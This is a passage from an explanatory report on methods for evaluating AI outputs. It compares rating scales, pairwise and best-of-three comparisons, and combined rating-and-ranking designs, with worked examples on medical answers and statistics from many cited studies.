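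The comparisons are only partly blind. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style of the outputs. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model could be influenced by its reputation.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated judge agreed with them 66% of the time. OpenAI offers the automated judge as a cheaper option but recommends human experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, keeps the blind comparison and the win-or-tie score but uses a language model as the judge. That judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 84%.

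Results for OpenAI's newer models are less complete. The company reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

### When scoring beats comparing

A comparison shows which output is better but not by how much, so it carries less information than two precise ratings. In the earlier example, system 2's outputs were better than system 1's by 0.3 standard deviations on average. If physicians compared one random output from each system, they would prefer system 2's output 58.4% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 275 pairs to detect the gap. With ratings on an ideal five-point scale, 190 outputs per system would be enough.

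Comparisons do better against yes-or-no judgements. Yes-or-no judgements also need 275 outputs per system when the threshold is in the ideal place, but they need 609 when about 90% of outputs pass. Comparisons still need only 275 pairs then, because physicians judge each output against another output, not a fixed threshold.

These figures assume that raters perceive quality equally well in every format. Comparisons can do better than graded ratings if people make smaller errors when comparing. Shah and colleagues tested this in seven experiments, each with 100 online workers. They randomly assigned each worker either to give every item a number or to choose between items in pairs. To compare the two formats, they converted the numbers into choices by treating the item with the higher number in each pair as the one chosen.

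| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

Two tasks, the taglines and the search results, had no correct answers, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. These tasks are the most like judging helpfulness, and comparing had only a small advantage in both. Comparing helped most with distances between cities, where workers may know which of two journeys is longer but have little idea of the number of miles.

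Comparing was also faster in all seven experiments. The median worker took 251 seconds to compare the taglines and 342 seconds to score them. But workers who compared items gave one answer per pair instead of one per item, which probably explains much of the difference.

Shah and colleagues then worked out when scores give better estimates than comparisons. Suppose people make n judgements about d items. If the judgements are scores with an error variance of σ_c², the mean squared error of an item's estimated quality is dσ_c²/n. If they are comparisons with an error variance of σ_o², it is a multiple of dσ_o²/n that depends on how widely quality varies compared with the size of the errors.

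The number of outputs (d) and the number of judgements (n) enter both expressions in the same way, so increasing either doesn't change which method is better. That depends on how much smaller people's errors are when they compare outputs than when they score them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives one condition under which comparing is better and another under which scoring is better, and leaves the cases in between undecided.

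An organiser can't use the theory to work out exactly where to switch. In the 2014 analysis, the upper limit on the multiple is at least 400,000 times the lower limit. Shah and colleagues sensibly recommend a small pilot with both methods on items whose true values are known. When they estimated the true values from five workers per method, comparisons gave much better estimates of distances (a squared error of 0.168 against 0.330) but slightly worse estimates of spelling mistakes (0.358 against 0.350). The rankings from comparisons were more accurate in both tasks.

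The two methods may also measure slightly different things. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six of these experiments and found stronger evidence in the more subjective tasks that direct choices differ from choices derived from scores. In ABC-Eval, which asked for subjective judgements of conversations, comparisons distinguished between fewer chatbots than ratings did.

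### Confidence, wordiness and flattery

A comparison draws attention to whatever differs between two outputs, even if the difference is irrelevant to the property being judged. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied this in four automated judges. They took pairs of answers, found which one the judge preferred, and had a language model rewrite the other to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing the two answers, but in only about 9% when scoring each answer from 1 to 7.

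A judge that gave nearly every answer the same score would also rarely switch, so the researchers tested accuracy too. They paired answers that followed all the formatting instructions with answers that broke one to three of them. At first, comparing and scoring both usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer sounded more confident, comparisons became much less accurate, while scores remained reliable.

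The automated judges also rarely declared a tie. When two answers followed the instructions equally well but differed in style, the judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. In a separate test, one judge preferred A over B and B over C, but not A over C, in 8% of cases, and another did so in 11%. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce such a cycle.

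Tripathi and colleagues did not test people, and experts may be better at ignoring style, though the lawyers' response to length is a reason for caution. Physicians in CQA-EVAL also gave longer answers higher marks when they rated whole answers one at a time, so the problem isn't limited to comparisons. An organiser can test a group of experts by rewriting a few outputs in a more confident tone, without changing the content, and checking how often the experts' choices change.

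## Choosing the best of three outputs

A physician who compares the three paracetamol answers in pairs makes three comparisons and reads each answer twice. In a best-of-three comparison, the physician sees all three together, reads each one once and picks the best. This reduces the reading, which took up most of the physicians' time in CQA-EVAL, but the physician must keep three texts in mind instead of two.

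"Best of three" can also mean a majority vote, in which three physicians each compare A with B and the answer with at least two votes wins. This makes the result for that pair more reliable but provides no information about C. If each physician independently picks the better answer 66.9% of the time, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did, a majority of three will pick it about 74% of the time. Three physicians can also choose among the same three answers, but then each answer might get one vote.

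### What one choice settles

If the physician picks B, the organiser learns that B is better than A and C, but not which of A and C is better. If the physician also names C as the worst, the organiser learns that A is better than C.

| Format | Outputs read | Pairs settled | Pairs per output read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Best of three | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Best and worst of three | 3 | 3 | 1 |

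*Discrete choice experiments*, a guide for communication researchers, describes naming the best and worst items as less demanding than ranking every item. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) explains that with four items, naming the best and worst shows which item ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs. That is 1.25 pairs per output read, but people in the Fraunhofer study found it hard to pick a best and a worst from four texts.

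Raters may use different standards to choose the best and worst outputs. A physician might pick the best answer for its clarity and the worst for its danger. In *Two for the price of one*, Huls, Lancsar and colleagues randomly assigned people to name the best and worst options, name the best and second best, or rank them all. They found that first choices differed from second choices. *Managing groundwater in a mining region* also mentions earlier warnings that best and worst choices can give inconsistent estimates of people's preferences. Evaluators should therefore examine best and worst choices separately before combining them.

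### From choices among three to scores

The usual model gives each output a score, θ. The chance that a rater picks output i as the best of three is

P(i is best) = e^θᵢ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂ + e^θ₃)

Suppose B has a score of 1, A has 0.5 and C has 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 5.37. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the expected share of raters' picks, about 51% for B, 31% for A and 19% for C. With only two outputs, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

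The evaluator calculates the probability of a full ranking by applying the formula again to the outputs that remain after each choice. A rater picks B first 51% of the time and then prefers A to C 62% of the time, so the order B, A, C has a probability of 32%. The reverse order, C, A, B, has a probability of 7%. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to analyse how 530 members of the public ranked four language models.

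The model can also show how much a choice is worth. The pairs that one choice settles are not separate pieces of evidence, because a physician who happens to overrate B will favour it over both A and C. For outputs of equal quality, the calculation is short:

1. The information in a choice is the sum of p(1 − p) over the options, where p is the chance that the rater picks each one.
2. For a pair, this is 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.5.
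3. For the best of three, it is 3 × ⅓ × ⅔ = 0.67, or 1.33 times as much as for a pair.
4. Naming the worst adds a choice between the remaining two, worth another 0.5. The total is 1.17, or 2.33 times as much as for a pair.

Per output read, a pairwise comparison is therefore worth 0.50 separate comparisons, picking the best of three 0.44, and picking the best and worst of three 0.78. If reading takes most of the time, picking only the best of three is slightly less efficient than comparing pairs. An organiser who shows three outputs should usually ask for the worst as well, since the physician has already read all three.

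The model also assumes that a third output takes votes from the other two in proportion to their popularity. This assumption fails when two outputs are nearly identical. Suppose 60 of 100 physicians prefer B to A, and the organiser adds a lightly edited copy of B. The model predicts 37.5 votes for each version of B and 25 for A. But the 60 physicians who prefer B would probably split their votes between its two versions, 30 each, and A would come first with 40. An evaluator could easily have this problem when comparing two versions of one system with a rival. Asking for the worst output would reveal it, because the same 60 physicians would name A.

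### Nine outputs in twelve sets

Suppose nine systems answer the same request. The nine outputs form 36 pairs, so comparing every pair means reading 72 texts. Twelve sets of three can cover each pair exactly once:

| Round | Sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1-2-3, 4-5-6, 7-8-9 |
| 2 | 1-4-7, 2-5-8, 3-6-9 |
| 3 | 1-5-9, 2-6-7, 3-4-8 |
| 4 | 1-6-8, 2-4-9, 3-5-7 |

With sets of three, raters read 36 texts instead of 72, which cuts reading time from 3.9 hours to about 2 at the 195 seconds per answer estimated from CQA-EVAL. Raters settle all 36 pairs if they name the best and worst in each set, but only 24 if they name just the best. Each round contains every output once, so four physicians could each take one round and read nine texts.

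Consumer researchers already use designs of this kind. In *Perceived Situational Appropriateness as a Predictor of Consumers' Food and Beverage Choices*, participants saw four products in four sets of three. From each set, they named the product they would be most likely to choose in a given situation, such as breakfast, and the one they would be least likely to choose. Each product appeared three times, and each pair appeared twice.

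Repetition can cancel out the time saved. In the Fraunhofer study, Popp and colleagues arranged eight texts in 14 sets of four for each of two properties, so every text appeared seven times per property. This repetition helps to explain why the best-worst format took longer than the five-point scale.

The overlap between pairs also makes false alarms more common. If two systems are equally good and every order of three outputs is equally likely, a test that treats the three pairs in each set as independent will wrongly report a difference between the systems about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The increase can be larger when the same raters judge many texts. In simulations of rating studies, *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* found that ignoring this repetition could make false alarms up to eight times as common. An evaluator can avoid both errors by fitting the choice model to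 whole rankings and allowing raters to differ in which system they prefer.

### Best-worst choices compared with rating scales

In *best-worst scaling*, judges pick the best and worst items in a set. Much of the evidence for it comes from single words. For *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had online workers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one format, workers rated each term on a nine-point scale. In the other, they saw four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's best-worst score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative.

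Each format received about 64,000 annotations. Splitting each format's annotations in half and scoring the terms from each half produced two rankings, which correlated at 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst choices needed only 30% as many annotations as the rating scale to reach a correlation of 0.95.

However, each annotation required reading one term with the rating scale and four with best-worst scaling. To reach 0.95, the scale needed ten annotations per term and best-worst scaling needed three, so workers had to read ten terms for every term on the list with the scale and 12 with best-worst scaling. Needing fewer annotations saves time with words, which take almost no time to read, but could save none with medical answers that take three minutes each.

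The best-worst format had a larger advantage for more complicated phrases. For positive phrases that contained a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 for the best-worst format and 0.17 for the rating scale. This is weak evidence that the format would also work better for long outputs, because the study included only 83 of these phrases and their scores may have covered a narrow range, which lowers correlations. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how mentally demanding the two tasks were.

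For *When is best-worst best?*, Hollis and Westbury (2018) collected best-worst choices for 1,040 words and compared them with earlier ratings and numerical estimates by other people. They tested how well each set of scores predicted the time people take to recognise a word. Best-worst estimates of the age at which people learn a word explained 44% of the variation in recognition times, compared with 35% for the earlier estimates. For pleasantness, best-worst scores did better with few judgements per word, but the rating scale did slightly better with 16.

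Hollis and Westbury suspect that the formats measure partly different things. The best-worst estimates of age correlated more strongly with word length (0.50 against 0.44), and they couldn't tell whether this reflected a bias or how people actually learn words. Their online participants took about three seconds to judge four words, whereas a physician would need almost ten minutes just to read three answers like those in CQA-EVAL.

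Studies of news summaries are closer to the task of judging AI outputs. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021), Tang, Fabbri and colleagues had online workers judge four models' summaries of 200 articles. Workers either picked the most and least factually consistent summary or rated each from 1 to 5. They saw all four summaries in both formats, which makes the comparison fairer than the one with single words. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* compared a full ranking of five summaries with a seven-point scale. The table shows how closely systems' scores from one half of the judgements correlate with their scores from the other half.

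| Texts and property | Choosing or ranking | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of about three sentences, factual consistency | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| One-sentence summaries, factual consistency | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| News summaries, coherence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| News summaries, repetition | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The large gap in the first row is for summaries that mostly scored 4 or 5 on the scale. Tang and colleagues suggest that choosing forced workers to look for differences between summaries that they would otherwise have given the same mark. The one-sentence summaries varied more in quality, and the scale worked well for them. (These correlations rest on only four or five systems, so small differences between them mean little.)

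Scores for repetition also clustered at the top of the scale, but ranking did worse there because most of the summaries had no repetition, which made any order arbitrary. A forced choice can therefore reveal small differences that a scale misses, but it adds noise when there is no difference. A physician asked to pick the most concise of three answers needs a way to mark them as equal if none contains wasted words.

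Tang and colleagues also asked workers to rate the size of the gap between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale. This raised the correlation from 0.88 to 0.92 for the longer summaries and from 0.90 to 0.93 for the shorter ones.

### Experts choosing among three outputs

In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026), 52 physicians ranked three answers to patients' questions from a Reddit forum. GPT-4 wrote one, Meta AI wrote another, and a verified physician on the forum wrote the third. Across 150 rankings, the mean ranks were 1.63 for GPT-4, 1.83 for Meta AI and 2.53 for the physicians, where 1 is best.

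Because the rankings are complete, they show which of any two answers ranked higher. GPT-4's answers ranked above the physicians' in 118 of 150 cases (79%) and above Meta AI's in 86 (57%). The mean ranks imply that Meta AI's answers ranked above the physicians' in about 74% of cases. The Bradley-Terry model, which gives each writer a single score, fits these results well. From the 57% and 74%, it would predict that GPT-4 beats the physicians in 80% of cases, close to the observed 79%.

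Choices among three can hide agreement. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, studied impressions, the short summaries that radiologists write in their reports on scans. Ten clinicians compared three impressions for each of 200 cancer scans. The original radiologist had written one, an AI model customised with the hospital's own data had written another, and a general-purpose model had written the third. The reported differences in preference imply these shares of first choices:

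| Who chose | Original | Custom model | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists who wrote the originals | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Other radiologists | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Cancer specialists | 30% | 36% | 34% |

The general model's impressions were about twice as long as the others. The second group of radiologists agreed fairly well about conciseness (alpha 0.67) but barely agreed about which impression they preferred (alpha 0.03). One likely reason is that the original impression and the custom model's were almost equally good, so the choice between them was nearly random. If the researchers had also asked for the worst impression, they could have checked whether the radiologists agreed in rejecting the long one.

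The cancer specialists, who read impressions to decide on treatment, had no clear preference and found the general model's version slightly clearer. An organiser therefore has to decide whose preference matters, as well as what "best" means. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (2026) defines "best" by giving experts an order of priorities for choosing among three AI analyses of a conversation. Identifying the right problem comes first, sound reasoning second and clarity third. For medical answers, a similar rule could put safety before conciseness.

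### Three long texts at once

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) used best-of-three choices with much longer outputs. They showed 411 finance professionals three AI-written company briefs side by side. The professionals picked the best brief for content, for formatting and overall, then wrote what they liked about the one they preferred and how to improve it.

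A language model then revised the top-ranked briefs, using either the written critiques or only the votes. In a blind test, 100 other professionals judged both kinds of revision better than the originals, so the experts' votes were enough to guide useful changes even without explanations. Revisions based on critiques added more financial substance, while those based on votes were better at removing irrelevant material.

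The three briefs averaged 315, 696 and 469 words, or 1,480 in total. Reading all three takes about six minutes at 240 words a minute, yet Ling and colleagues aimed for questions that professionals could answer in under five minutes per set. If that target included the reading, some professionals probably skimmed.

Legal documents would make the problem worse. Three outputs of 1,500 words each take about 19 minutes to read, and by the end a lawyer may have forgotten how the first one handled an important exception. Going back to check uses up the time the format was meant to save. Before using sets of three for documents this long, an organiser could show each lawyer a few sets twice, with the outputs in a different order. If lawyers often switch their choice to whichever output they read last, pairs would be safer.

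## Using ratings and comparisons together

An absolute rating shows whether an output is good enough, and a comparison can separate two outputs that got the same rating. An organiser who needs both can collect both, often from a single reading.

*DeepSpecs* (Manvattira, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used both ratings and comparisons to test a system that answers engineers' questions about 5G mobile network standards. A language model compared the system's answers to 573 questions with GPT-4o's, and also scored them out of 5 using a rubric for each question. Experts edited the rubrics and judged 144 of the comparisons themselves, agreeing with the language model on 92.4% of them.

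The strongest version of DeepSpecs beat GPT-4o in 95.4% of comparisons, but its average rubric score was only 3.29. GPT-4.1, the language model inside that version, beat GPT-4o in 87.2% of comparisons when used alone, with an average score of 2.67, so GPT-4o was fairly easy to beat. An engineer who saw only the win rate would expect much better answers than the system gives.

### Pass or fail, then compare

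In the simplest combined design, physicians give each output a yes or no and then compare only the outputs that pass. Suppose an organiser wants to find the most concise of the safe-to-send answers to the paracetamol question. Three physicians judge answers A (complete but padded), B (complete and short) and C (short, but without the warning about cold remedies).

| Question | Physician 1 | Physician 2 | Physician 3 | Result |
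|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A safe to send as it stands? | yes | yes | yes | passes |
| Is B safe to send as it stands? | yes | yes | yes | passes |
| Is C safe to send as it stands? | no | no | yes | fails |
| Which is more concise, A or B? | B | B | B | B wins |

An answer passes if at least two physicians say yes. Physician 3 passed C on the assumption that patients read the leaflet in the packet, but the other two disagreed. The organiser can conclude that B is the most concise answer that is safe to send. The yes-or-no judgements alone would have left A and B tied, and C might well have won a comparison of all three on conciseness, because it is a sentence shorter than B.

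The result depends on a single vote. If physician 2 had also passed C, C would have entered the comparison and could have won. For a question about safety, the organiser might require all three physicians to say yes, or send split decisions to more physicians.

The comparison adds little work if the same physicians make it right after rating the answers. At the speeds estimated from CQA-EVAL, one more choice takes about 15 seconds, while a new physician would need six and a half minutes just to read two answers.

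A different problem arises when an evaluator uses this design to compare systems. Suppose two systems each answer 100 requests:

| Which outputs passed | Requests | System 1 wins | System 2 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 22 | 33 |
| Only system 1's | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Only system 2's | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **62** | **38** |

System 2 wins 60% of the comparisons in which both outputs pass, but it fails on 40 requests, while system 1 fails on only five. A report that gave only the 60% would favour the less reliable system. Petrov and colleagues had a good reason to compare only correct proofs, since wrong ones can look elegant, but results from such comparisons should be reported with the pass rates. The table gives a single total by also counting a win when only one system passes, but this means that losing with an unsafe answer counts the same as losing with a wordy one.

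### Grade everything, then compare the ties

With a graded scale, the organiser can collect a mark for every output and ask for comparisons only where a physician gave two outputs the same mark. Even careful experts often give tied marks. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis which found that reviewers at a 2016 machine-learning conference gave equal scores to more than 30% of the pairs of papers they reviewed. Ties were even more frequent among the better papers, which the conference most needed to tell apart.

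One way to combine ratings and rankings is to treat a mark of 4 as anything from 3.5 to 4.5. If a physician gives three answers a 4 and then ranks them, the evaluator might record them as 4.25, 4 and 3.75, which keeps the physician's order but uses arbitrary spacing. Liu and colleagues developed a more careful method for turning scores and rankings into decimal scores. On reviews from a 2017 conference, it made about 30% fewer ranking errors than the best alternative they tested.

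Their method assumes that reviewers never rank a paper above one to which they gave a higher score. People do this fairly often, however. Gallo, Pearce and colleagues (2023), in *A new approach to grant review assessments*, therefore use a model that accepts such conflicts. Each proposal has a quality p, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, and p predicts both kinds of data:

- **Ratings:** on a scale from 0 to M, a proposal's expected mark is M × p, with random variation around it.
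- **Rankings:** the probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−θd). Here d is the number of pairs that the reviewer ordered differently from the order of the p values, and θ measures how closely reviewers follow that order.

If θ is 1, a ranking with one pair the wrong way round is about 0.37 times as likely as a ranking with none. The evaluator looks for the values of p that best fit all the marks and rankings together.

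Gallo and colleagues illustrate the model with 16 imaginary reviewers who mark proposals from 0 (best) to 4. Proposal 1 has a worse average mark than proposal 2 (0.81 against 0.44), but 14 reviewers rank it higher. The model gives the two proposals almost identical quality scores, with proposal 1 just ahead. The other two reviewers gave proposal 1 a 3, and the researchers regard them as outliers whose influence should be limited. That is reasonable if the two were just harsh. But when physicians are rating AI answers, the two outliers might be the only ones to notice a dangerous dose. The model would then play down the most important judgement in the data, whereas a pass-or-fail question would at least record two fails.

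On a real panel of 12 reviewers and 28 proposals, combining marks with rankings produced nearly the same list as using average marks alone. The rankings broke two ties and moved one proposal below three others with slightly worse averages. They affected only close decisions, where a funder would want the extra data.

Comparing only the ties leaves the pairs with different marks unchecked. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, raters' separate marks favoured one response and their direct choice favoured the other in 12% of cases. An organiser can include a few pairs with different marks to see how often this happens. Physicians should also be free to leave a pair unranked, because answers with unrelated faults can be hard to rank. Liu and colleagues mention the similar difficulty of choosing between a paper with an incomplete evaluation and one with narrow applications.

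### Compare, and state how much better

In a third design, annotators report how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), paid annotators rated each of two responses from 0 to 4 on properties including helpfulness and verbosity. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3), and explained why. They could not declare a tie, but could answer that neither response was valid.

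The written guidelines specified which differences justified each strength of preference. "Much better" applied if only one response was correct, and "slightly better" only if both were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. If two responses were otherwise tied, annotators were to prefer the shorter. Under these rules, B would be "slightly better" or "better" than A, and a correct answer would be "much better" than one with a dangerous dose.

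Evaluators can average how strongly annotators prefer one output over another, using negative numbers for one output and positive numbers for the other. If three annotators answer −1, −1 and 1, the average is −0.33, which Wang and colleagues rounded to 0, or no overall preference. Agreement between annotators on the raw preferences, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.49. Labels for strength bring back the thresholds that comparisons are meant to avoid, since one physician may say "better" where another says "much better".

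Agreement rose to 0.88 after the researchers kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped pairs with widely spread answers or no overall preference. This filtering may be sensible for training data, which can do without difficult cases, but an evaluator can't use it to show that physicians agree, because it removes their disagreements.

The "neither is valid" option only partly replaces a pass-or-fail question. It identifies pairs in which both responses are bad, but if one response is good and the other dangerous, the data show only a strong preference.

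Wang and colleagues wanted the data to train *reward models*, which score outputs in place of people. They tested these models on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 response pairs in which the model should score the better response higher.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness marks | 93.0 |
| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength | 92.7 |
| Marks, then preferences with strength | 93.7 |

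To use the strength of each preference, the researchers in effect counted "much better" as three votes and "better" as two. This closed most of the gap between preferences and ratings. Combining the two helped slightly more, but the combined model also learned from more annotations, so a second round of ratings might have helped as much. A refined version scored 94.1 on RewardBench and led its public leaderboard in October 2024.

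Annotators had an overall preference for one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness marks. Some of this agreement could be chance, so it is weaker evidence that they could detect fine differences than the percentage suggests. Three people who each picked a slight preference at random would all favour the same response 25% of the time. Some pairs had four or five annotators, and keeping only the three most similar answers raises that figure to 63% with four and 100% with five. The rule about preferring the shorter response could also produce agreement without any difference in helpfulness.

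### Whether the first judgement colours the second

A physician who has just rated output A a 4 and output C a 2 may feel obliged to prefer A, even if C looks better when the two are side by side. The comparison then adds little information, and its close agreement with the ratings makes the data look more reliable than they are.

In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators marked both responses just before choosing between them, and their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness marks. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters did the two tasks at different times, and the correlation was only 0.55. Part of the gap probably comes from annotators staying consistent with marks they had just given. But Wang and colleagues also averaged across several annotators and removed outliers, which raises a correlation, so it's unclear how much of the gap this consistency explains.

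The grant reviewers had an even stronger cue, because they saw the panel's average score for each proposal before ranking the proposals. A reviewer could therefore follow colleagues' opinions without reconsidering the proposals.

Earlier ratings are less of a problem if physicians compare only outputs they rated the same, since neither output starts with an advantage. For other pairs, an organiser can have half the physicians compare first and rate afterwards. If the two halves have similar preferences, the order probably doesn't matter much. Using different physicians for the two tasks removes the influence of earlier ratings, but every output needs a second reading, and any conflict between the ratings and comparisons might come from the change of people.

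### When ratings and preferences disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) gave an early warning in *Peering Through Preferences* that ratings and comparisons can conflict. Thirteen online workers rated 1,000 responses from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the same responses in 500 pairs and chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgements for each response and each pair, then checked whether the ratings implied the same preferences as the comparisons.

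| Marks and choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 41% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

Bansal and colleagues describe ratings and comparisons as disagreeing in about 60% of cases, but the two formats directly contradicted each other much less often. When both produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

Much of the conflict may be noise. The researchers measured agreement between workers who made choices by comparing a fourth worker with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. These workers agreed 62.7% of the time. Agreement between formats, scored the same way, was 63.1%, so changing the format caused about as much conflict as asking another worker. The format may still have had some effect of its own, because combined judgements should be steadier than one worker's.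 The conflicts also tended to involve responses of similar quality, for which small errors can reverse the result.

Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that the two formats may measure different things. But each rater's own marks and choices matched 60% of the time, about as often as two different people's choices did (59%). Because no one repeated the same task, it's hard to tell how much of the inconsistency came from the format and how much from the raters. Raters seriously disagreed on different pairs in each format, which fits either explanation. Combining the two sets of data barely changed agreement (an alpha of 0.45, compared with 0.44 for preferences alone), so adding a second format doesn't always make judgements more reliable.

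Ratings and comparisons sometimes measure different things, so their results can differ and both be right. A physician can give outputs A and B a 4 because both fit the description of a 4, and still prefer B. Gallo and colleagues point out that people may rate two things against different standards and then rank them against each other. A proposal can therefore get a good but unexceptional mark and still come first in a weak group.

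A physician may also weigh properties differently in the two formats. They might give C a low mark for its missing warning when reading it alone, but choose it over A because A's six paragraphs of padding look worse beside C's two sentences. In one of Bansal and colleagues' examples, workers choosing between responses liked one for its density, while workers giving marks penalised it for being dense and not following the instructions. They also describe the opposite pattern, in which denser responses got higher marks but accuracy decided the choice, so there is no simple rule about which property each format favours.

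An organiser can investigate by having physicians judge some outputs again in the same format and some in the other. If physicians' two sets of marks imply the same preference 85% of the time, but their marks match their direct choices only 60% of the time, the format is changing their judgements. If both figures are near 60%, the main problem is noise, and more physicians would help. Written reasons can show whether physicians gave qualities different weights in the two formats. If they did, the organiser has to decide which weights suit the purpose. Patients usually see one answer, with no shorter one beside it, which is a reason to trust the separate ratings when deciding what is safe to send.

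The format can affect which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models on a language model's judgements, one on ratings and the other on comparisons. Each reward model then selected the best of 64 responses to each of 553 new requests. People compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model's selections added to the win rate of unselected responses.

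| How people judged | Selected by the model trained on marks | Selected by the model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choices | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Marks from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Each reward model did better in the format it was trained on. The difference in the first row is only about two standard errors, and the difference in the second could easily be chance. The results don't establish a reversal, but a team that used only direct choices would have reported a clear winner that the marks didn't support.

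### Yes or no for faults, rankings for the result

*VideoWeaver* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ratings and rankings for different purposes. It tested AI agents that make long videos by planning scenes, generating clips and joining them. An automated judge scored most of the 13 criteria as yes or no, such as whether characters stayed consistent between clips, and explained each verdict. The agents used this feedback to improve their methods. For the final comparison, three people with different backgrounds, including film studies, ranked nine videos for each request without knowing which system had made each one.

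The researchers chose yes-or-no judgements for diagnosis because evaluators can spot an obvious mismatch between sound and picture more reliably than they can distinguish "slightly coherent" from "moderately coherent". Three people labelled 200 cases and were unanimous on 67% of the judgements. Three people who each said yes at random 80% of the time would be unanimous on 52%, so 67% is not especially high.

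Two of the systems had almost the same average on the criteria for finished videos (0.565 and 0.567), but people ranked the second much higher (4.59 points out of 8, compared with 3.41). The first system met the request's requirements more often (44% against 30%), while the second did better on format (90% against 72%) and on telling a coherent story (65% against 51%). The average gives these criteria equal weight, but people may have weighted them unequally when ranking the videos, which could explain the difference.

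The system with the highest average on these criteria, 0.691, came third in the human rankings. The yes-or-no format, the automated judge, or both could explain this conflict, because the judge agreed with people on just 68% to 80% of judgements for every criterion about finished videos except the one on format. A physician panel could avoid this ambiguity if the same physicians answered the yes-or-no questions and ranked the outputs, with a break between the two tasks.

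The ranking score also favoured systems that often tied. First place earned 8 points, second place 7 and so on, but two videos tied for first got 8 points each and the next got 6, so each tie added points to the total. Giving both videos 7.5 points, the average for first and second place, would remove that advantage.
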